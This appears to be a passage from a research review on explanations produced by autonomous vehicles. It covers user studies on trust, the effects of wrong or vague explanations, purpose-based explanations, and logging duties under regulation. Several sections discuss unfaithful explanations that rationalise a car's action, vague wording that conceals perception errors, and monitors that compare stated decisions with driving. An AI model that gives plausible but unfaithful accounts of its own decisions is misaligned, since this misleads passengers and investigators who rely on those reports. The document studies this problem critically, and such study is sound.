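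Another option is to look for a different path that matches the text. Yu and colleagues describe a system by Wu and co-workers that does this for tabletop robots by simulating several actions and choosing one whose outcome fits the written plan. In a car, this would be risky whenever the text is wrong. Yu and colleagues judged a third of Alpamayo 1.5's 150 sentences unreliable, mostly because they misdescribed the scene. When MindDrive's stated decision and path disagreed on recorded drives, the decision was wrong in 71% of cases and the path in 13%, so making the path follow the words would usually have made the driving worse in those cases.

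Slowing down whenever the words and motion disagree avoids having to decide which is right, but each false alarm would cause needless braking. Yu and colleagues tested their monitors only on stored outputs, so it isn't known whether acting on the alarms would make a car safer.

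## Do explanations help passengers, safety drivers and investigators?

The harm a false explanation can do depends on who receives it and how they use it. A passenger who can't take over mostly wants to know that the car has detected a red light and what it will do next. A safety driver in a test car needs a warning early enough to brake. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car travels 28 metres while the driver listens to a two-second sentence. An engineer or accident investigator has more time, but needs a record they can use to work out what caused the car's behaviour.

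Most experiments in this area recorded how people felt about an explanation. Few tested whether it helped them do anything.

### Telling a driver what the car is doing, and why

In *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014), 64 students drove a simulated car that braked by itself in emergencies. The students did the rest of the driving, including all the steering. About a second before the car braked, one group heard "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard both in one sentence, and the last heard nothing.

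Drivers who heard only what the car was doing drove worst, crossing the edge of the road 2.81 times on average. Those who heard both the action and the reason drove most safely, with 1.06 crossings. Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" made drivers passive because they took it to mean that the car was in charge. But the combined message left drivers feeling worst on a measure of anxiety, annoyance and frustration, perhaps because they had too much to take in at once. They felt best when they didn't hear the action.

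People often cite this study, but its evidence is fairly weak. It found a significant effect on only one of six measures of safe driving. The probability of a result that strong by chance is about 0.01, or about 0.06 after a standard correction for six tests. The paper also reports a probability below 0.001 for the effect on feelings, but its test statistic implies about 0.02. It describes higher scores as more positive, yet reports a higher score for the group that felt worse.

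Drivers' ability to judge the car correctly is a more useful outcome than their comfort. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) describes explanations designed around situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening nearby and what is likely to happen next. The explanations helped drivers orient themselves in unexpected situations and assess the car's behaviour accurately. Trust and acceptance also rose.

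### What passengers want to know

Passengers don't share the driving, so their needs may differ. In *What and When to Explain?*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) tested visual explanations in cars on real roads, using mixed reality to add graphics to the passenger's view. The graphics showed what the car had detected, its attention, or both, and appeared either all the time or only in risky situations. Showing what the car had detected improved trust, perceived safety and awareness of the situation without adding mental effort, even though it gave no reason for the car's actions.

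Kim and Kim (2025), in *Human-centric Intelligibility for Automated Vehicles*, found displays of detected objects more effective than attention heat maps for building trust and awareness. They also conclude that passengers need to understand what the car is doing rather than why, which seems to conflict with earlier research. *When2Talk* (2026) reviews that research and notes that giving reasons for an action can improve understanding and trust more than describing the action alone.

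The disagreement is partly about the meaning of "what", which can refer to the car's action or to what the car has detected. The message "Car is braking" adds little for a passenger who can feel the braking. An outline around the red light shows that the car has detected it, which is probably what a nervous passenger wants to know. Most people can work out from the outline why the car is stopping.

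An inferred reason for braking may be wrong, because an end-to-end network can detect the traffic light and still brake for the queue ahead.

### Choosing the moment

*TimelyTale* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments by Haspiel, Du and their co-workers in which explanations built more trust when given before the car acted than afterwards. But an early explanation has to describe a plan, which can change a moment later, as Commit2Drive's plans often did. A passenger who hears "stopping for the red light" two seconds early may therefore be hearing about a plan that the car is about to drop.

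*Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2024) describes a study in which people agreed more on the need for explanations of near-crashes and emergencies than of ordinary driving. By that standard, a car would need to explain a sudden stop at a green light but not a routine stop at a red one.

Whether explanations help also depends on what the passenger is doing. Hong, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Enhancing passenger-vehicle interaction through multimodal explanation for unexpected behaviors*, put 70 people in a simulated driverless car that behaved unexpectedly in eight situations. Half had another task. Explanations improved the experience for those who were free to watch the road, and speech worked better than text. For those who were busy, speech and text together were worse than no explanation. The study divided participants into eight groups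 of about nine, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

*TimelyTale* is about predicting when a passenger will want an explanation. Participants rode on real roads in a car that seemed to drive itself but had a hidden human driver. They reported when they wanted an explanation and what it should cover. The car's motion and the passengers' physiological signals were among the best predictors of these requests. A car could therefore use a jolt or a racing pulse as a cue to give an explanation, but there might be no such cue if it drove smoothly through a red light it had failed to detect.

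### Wrong explanations from a car that drives well

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested the effect of wrong explanations for correct driving. They showed 232 people videos, 10 to 30 seconds long, of a simulated car that always drove correctly and lawfully. Each person saw nine situations in three versions. In one situation, the correct version was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The second version gave the wrong reason, a cyclist instead of a pedestrian. The third also gave the wrong action, describing the car as merging right while it was slowing down.

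| Measure | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation, 0 to 10 | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Comfort relying on the car, 0 to 10 | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in the car's driving, 0 to 10 | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

A wrong reason alone lowered confidence in the driving by 1.48 points, and stating the wrong action as well lowered it by another 0.84. Confidence fell further when the wrongly stated action would have caused an accident if carried out. Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that the explanation affected ratings of the driving at all, since the driving was identical. Similarly, in *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations* (Colley, Rädler and colleagues, 2022), people who disliked a visualisation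 also thought less of the car's abilities.

The participants may have been reasoning sensibly. If the explanation reflects what the car detected, calling a pedestrian a cyclist is evidence of faulty perception, and the next mistake might matter more. If a separate text generator wrote the sentence, the error may be unrelated to how the car drives. The participants could not tell which kind of system they were watching.

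Participants saw each drive three times with different explanations, which probably made the errors stand out. Wrong explanations did worse than correct ones, but the study included no drives without explanations, so it can't show whether a correct explanation is better than none. *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019) notes that explanations have not always increased people's trust in automated cars or their preference for them.

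### Hiding mistakes behind vague words

One way to avoid obvious errors is to give less detail. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *A transparency paradox?*, tested this with 39 people who took three simulated drives in virtual reality, each about four minutes long. In one drive the car's spoken explanations were vague, for example "stopping because of the traffic sign on my lane", which conceals the type of signal and its colour. In the other two they were specific, for example "Stopping because traffic light is red on my lane."

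The specific explanations exposed errors in the perception software. In one drive, one of the 22 explanations was wrong because the software had misclassified a car as a van. In the other, 12 of the 24 were wrong, including one that described a green light as switched off. The researchers made sure none of these errors affected the driving. Participants then rated each drive from 1 to 7.

| Explanations | Perceived safety | Anxiety | Urge to take over |
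|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Specific, 12 of 24 wrong | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

Passengers were more anxious when the explanations contained frequent visible errors than when they were vague or were specific with one small mistake. They felt no safer with the vague explanations than with the specific ones that had one mistake. This suggests that passengers will tolerate an occasional harmless error, although some may not have noticed that the explanation called a car a van.

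Some of the difference between explanation types could come from the roads, because each type had its own route through the simulated town. The researchers varied the order of the drives and gave the routes similar events, but they did not swap the routes between types.

Omeiza and colleagues call their problem a transparency paradox because different people need different amounts of detail. A passenger gains little from learning that the car confused a van with a bus. A developer can use the same information to improve the perception software, and a remote operator can use it to decide when to step in. The car could log the specific explanation and give the passenger a vaguer one. That would be reasonable for harmless confusions, but the vaguer explanation would also keep passengers calm in a car that got half of its detections wrong.

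### People explain cars by their purpose

The content of an explanation matters as well as its accuracy and detail. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) studied which kinds of explanation people give for driving and which they prefer. They compared teleological explanations, which give a purpose ("the car stopped to let the pedestrians cross"), with mechanistic ones ("the car stopped because the light turned red") and counterfactual ones ("with a green light, the car would have driven on").

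First, 54 people watched short animations of traffic seen from above. Each person saw seven of the 14 scenarios. In one, a car slowed at a corner where a building blocked the view, then stopped for pedestrians. In another, a ball rolled into the road and the car braked sharply before a child appeared. The participants knew where the car was going. For each scenario, they described what the car did, then answered three prompts to explain it, one for each kind of explanation. Half of them read that the car was self-driving, and the rest read only that it was a car.

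Then 382 other people rated the 986 usable explanations, excluding the plain descriptions. Each rater saw one scenario and 13 explanations of it. They judged how much each explanation concerned the car's goals, other road users, or the road layout and traffic laws. They also rated whether it was satisfying, complete and detailed enough, and the researchers averaged these three ratings into a quality score. The explanations and more than 5,000 sets of ratings form a public dataset called Human Explanations for Autonomous Driving Decisions (HEADD).

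The more an explanation seemed to be about the car's goals, the better people rated it. Of the features tested, this was the best predictor of both an explanation's rated quality and whether people felt it helped them judge when to trust the car. For the scene with the hidden crossing, people gave 4.8 out of 5 to an explanation that the car acted "to obey traffic laws and maintain the safety of the pedestrians", and 2 to an explanation that the zebra crossing had influenced it "a bit".

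Phrases that suggest purpose, such as "wait to" or "in order to", also appeared in 38% of the plain descriptions, where nobody had asked for a purpose. This is a loose test, because "waited for pedestrians to cross" may simply describe what happened. Of the explanations that people rated, 73% mixed at least two kinds.

The preference for purpose is less clear when the explanations are grouped by prompt. Teleological and mechanistic prompts both produced better-rated explanations than the counterfactual prompt, but the advantages were small and almost equal, at 0.09 and 0.10 in the statistical model. The counterfactual prompt was also at a disadvantage, because answering it meant describing changes to the scene that would make the car act differently, while the other two called for an account of what the car had done.

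The result may also have arisen because the raters, unlike the people who wrote the explanations, did not know the car's destination, so an explanation that mentioned the goal could give them new information. The same people also rated both how purposeful and how good an explanation was, so a favourable overall impression could have raised both ratings.

Gyevnar and colleagues found no difference between explanations written about a self-driving car and those written about an ordinary one. They conclude that people readily explain machines in terms of goals and intentions. The evidence for this is good for the people who wrote the explanations but weaker for those who rated them, because the questions about quality always referred to a self-driving car.

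### What this means for heat maps and causes

A heat map can't express a purpose. When it highlights a traffic light, the viewer still has to infer that the car stopped to avoid cross traffic. Gyevnar and colleagues similarly see no straightforward way to produce explanations of purpose with SHAP, a popular tool that assigns each input a share of the credit for a decision. Heat maps may still suit an engineer who wants to know which part of the image mattered, but they are a poor default for passengers.

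Mechanistic sentences did much better in the study. "Stopping because the light is red" is short and familiar, and a developer could add the purpose, as in "stopping at the red light to let the crossing traffic through". But it is hard to know whether the planner has that purpose. CEMA can compare the rewards that its planner expects from different actions. A network that learned by copying human drivers has no such rewards to compare, so "to keep the pedestrians safe" may describe the aims of those drivers or the hopes of its designers. Explanations that give a purpose, the kind people like best, may therefore be the hardest to check in an end-to-end network.

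Counterfactuals have the same problem. "If the light had been green, the car would have driven on" is a claim about the planner, and an engineer can test it by changing the light. "If the car had not stopped, it would have hit someone" gives a purpose for stopping and is probably more satisfying, but it would be true whatever had made the car stop.

People's satisfaction with an explanation may also be a poor guide to its usefulness. Gyevnar and colleagues leave open whether explanations of purpose help people predict what a car will do. They cite research on simpler systems in which counterfactual explanations improved prediction, and the OCTET user study found the same improvement with counterfactual images of road scenes. They also warn that describing what a car "wanted" could draw attention away from its designers after an accident.

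### How much should an explanation change trust?

*TimelyTale* argues that the aim should be calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the car can do. Too little trust keeps people from using a capable car, and too much leads them to use it in conditions it can't handle. An explanation that raises trust therefore helps only if people trusted the car too little before.

Faithfulness determines how much a passenger should learn from an explanation. Suppose a passenger thinks there is a 2% chance that the car's perception is seriously faulty. Suppose also that faulty perception would make half of the explanations wrong, and sound perception only 5% of them. When the passenger hears a wrong explanation, the odds of a fault should change as follows:

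odds after = odds before × P(wrong | faulty) ÷ P(wrong | sound)

The ratio is 0.50 ÷ 0.05, or 10, so the probability of a fault rises from 2% to about 17%. Ten correct explanations in a row would instead lower it from 2% to about 0.003%. Both changes in trust are justified because the explanations depend on the state of the car's perception.

Suppose instead that the sentences come from a separate text generator, which has its own view of the road and makes mistakes 5% of the time whether or not the car's perception is faulty. The ratio is then 1, so neither the wrong sentence nor the ten correct ones should change the passenger's mind. They almost certainly would, because they sound just like sentences based on the car's own perception. The generator would reassure passengers equally well whether or not the car's perception was faulty.

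An explanation that lowers trust can therefore be useful. A safety driver should become more alert when the display repeatedly misidentifies traffic lights, and so should a remote assistant who helps driverless cars out of difficulty. Brandt et al. (2025) warn in *Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles to Support Remote Assistant's Understanding* that false transparency or badly chosen explanations can make such people complacent. Lower trust is undesirable when the error comes only from the text generator, or when the error could never affect the driving and the listener can do nothing about it.

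These experiments leave out the most worrying case, in which an explanation describes the scene correctly but gives the wrong reason for the car's action. The errors in the studies by Kaufman, Omeiza and their colleagues were about the scene, so an attentive person could notice them. If a car stopped for a queue at a red light and its explanation mentioned only the light, people would see no error and would probably give the explanation the top satisfaction rating. A better experiment would show people several such stops and then ask them to predict what the car will do at a red light with no queue.

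### A duty to record and a duty to explain

Vehicle law deals mostly with records and evidence of safety, and much less with explanations for passengers. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, leaves vehicles largely to the existing rules under which authorities approve a vehicle type before it goes on sale. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems include automatic logging and outputs that users can interpret. These requirements don't apply directly to vehicles covered by the approval rules, but the European Commission must take them into account when it writes new vehicle rules for AI safety components. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that seriously affect them, such as a refusal of credit, but this right doesn't entitle a passenger to know why a car braked.

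UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires the car to record certain events and when they happened, including switching the system on or off, a request for the driver to take over, and the start of an emergency manoeuvre. Ordinary braking is not one of these events. For some events, the car must also record a reason from a fixed list, such as the driver overriding the system by steering. The UN's broader regulation on automated driving systems also relies on stored data, together with a safety case, the manufacturer's documented argument that the system is safe enough.

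The voluntary standard IEEE 7001, published in 2021, comes closer to a duty to explain. It defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for several groups, including users and accident investigators. At level 3 for users, a system has to answer questions such as "why did you just do that?", and at level 4 it also has to explain what it would do in a given situation. The standard doesn't set the level a product must reach. Its definition of transparency requires information to be honest and relevant to the causes of the behaviour, which is close to requiring faithfulness.

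A duty to record need not include explanations, and a car that explains every stop may still keep no useful evidence. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) suggests saving a continuous history of actions, scenes and explanations for forensic investigation. Such a log would preserve what the passengers heard, which may matter in a dispute. But if the explanations were rationalisations, logging them with accurate times would not make them evidence of why the car acted as it did.

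To check whether a red light caused a stop, an investigator needs to rerun the decision with the light changed to green. That requires a record of the camera images, the car's recent motion, the route and the exact software version. A planner such as Alpamayo-R1's starts each plan from random noise, so the record would also have to include that noise.
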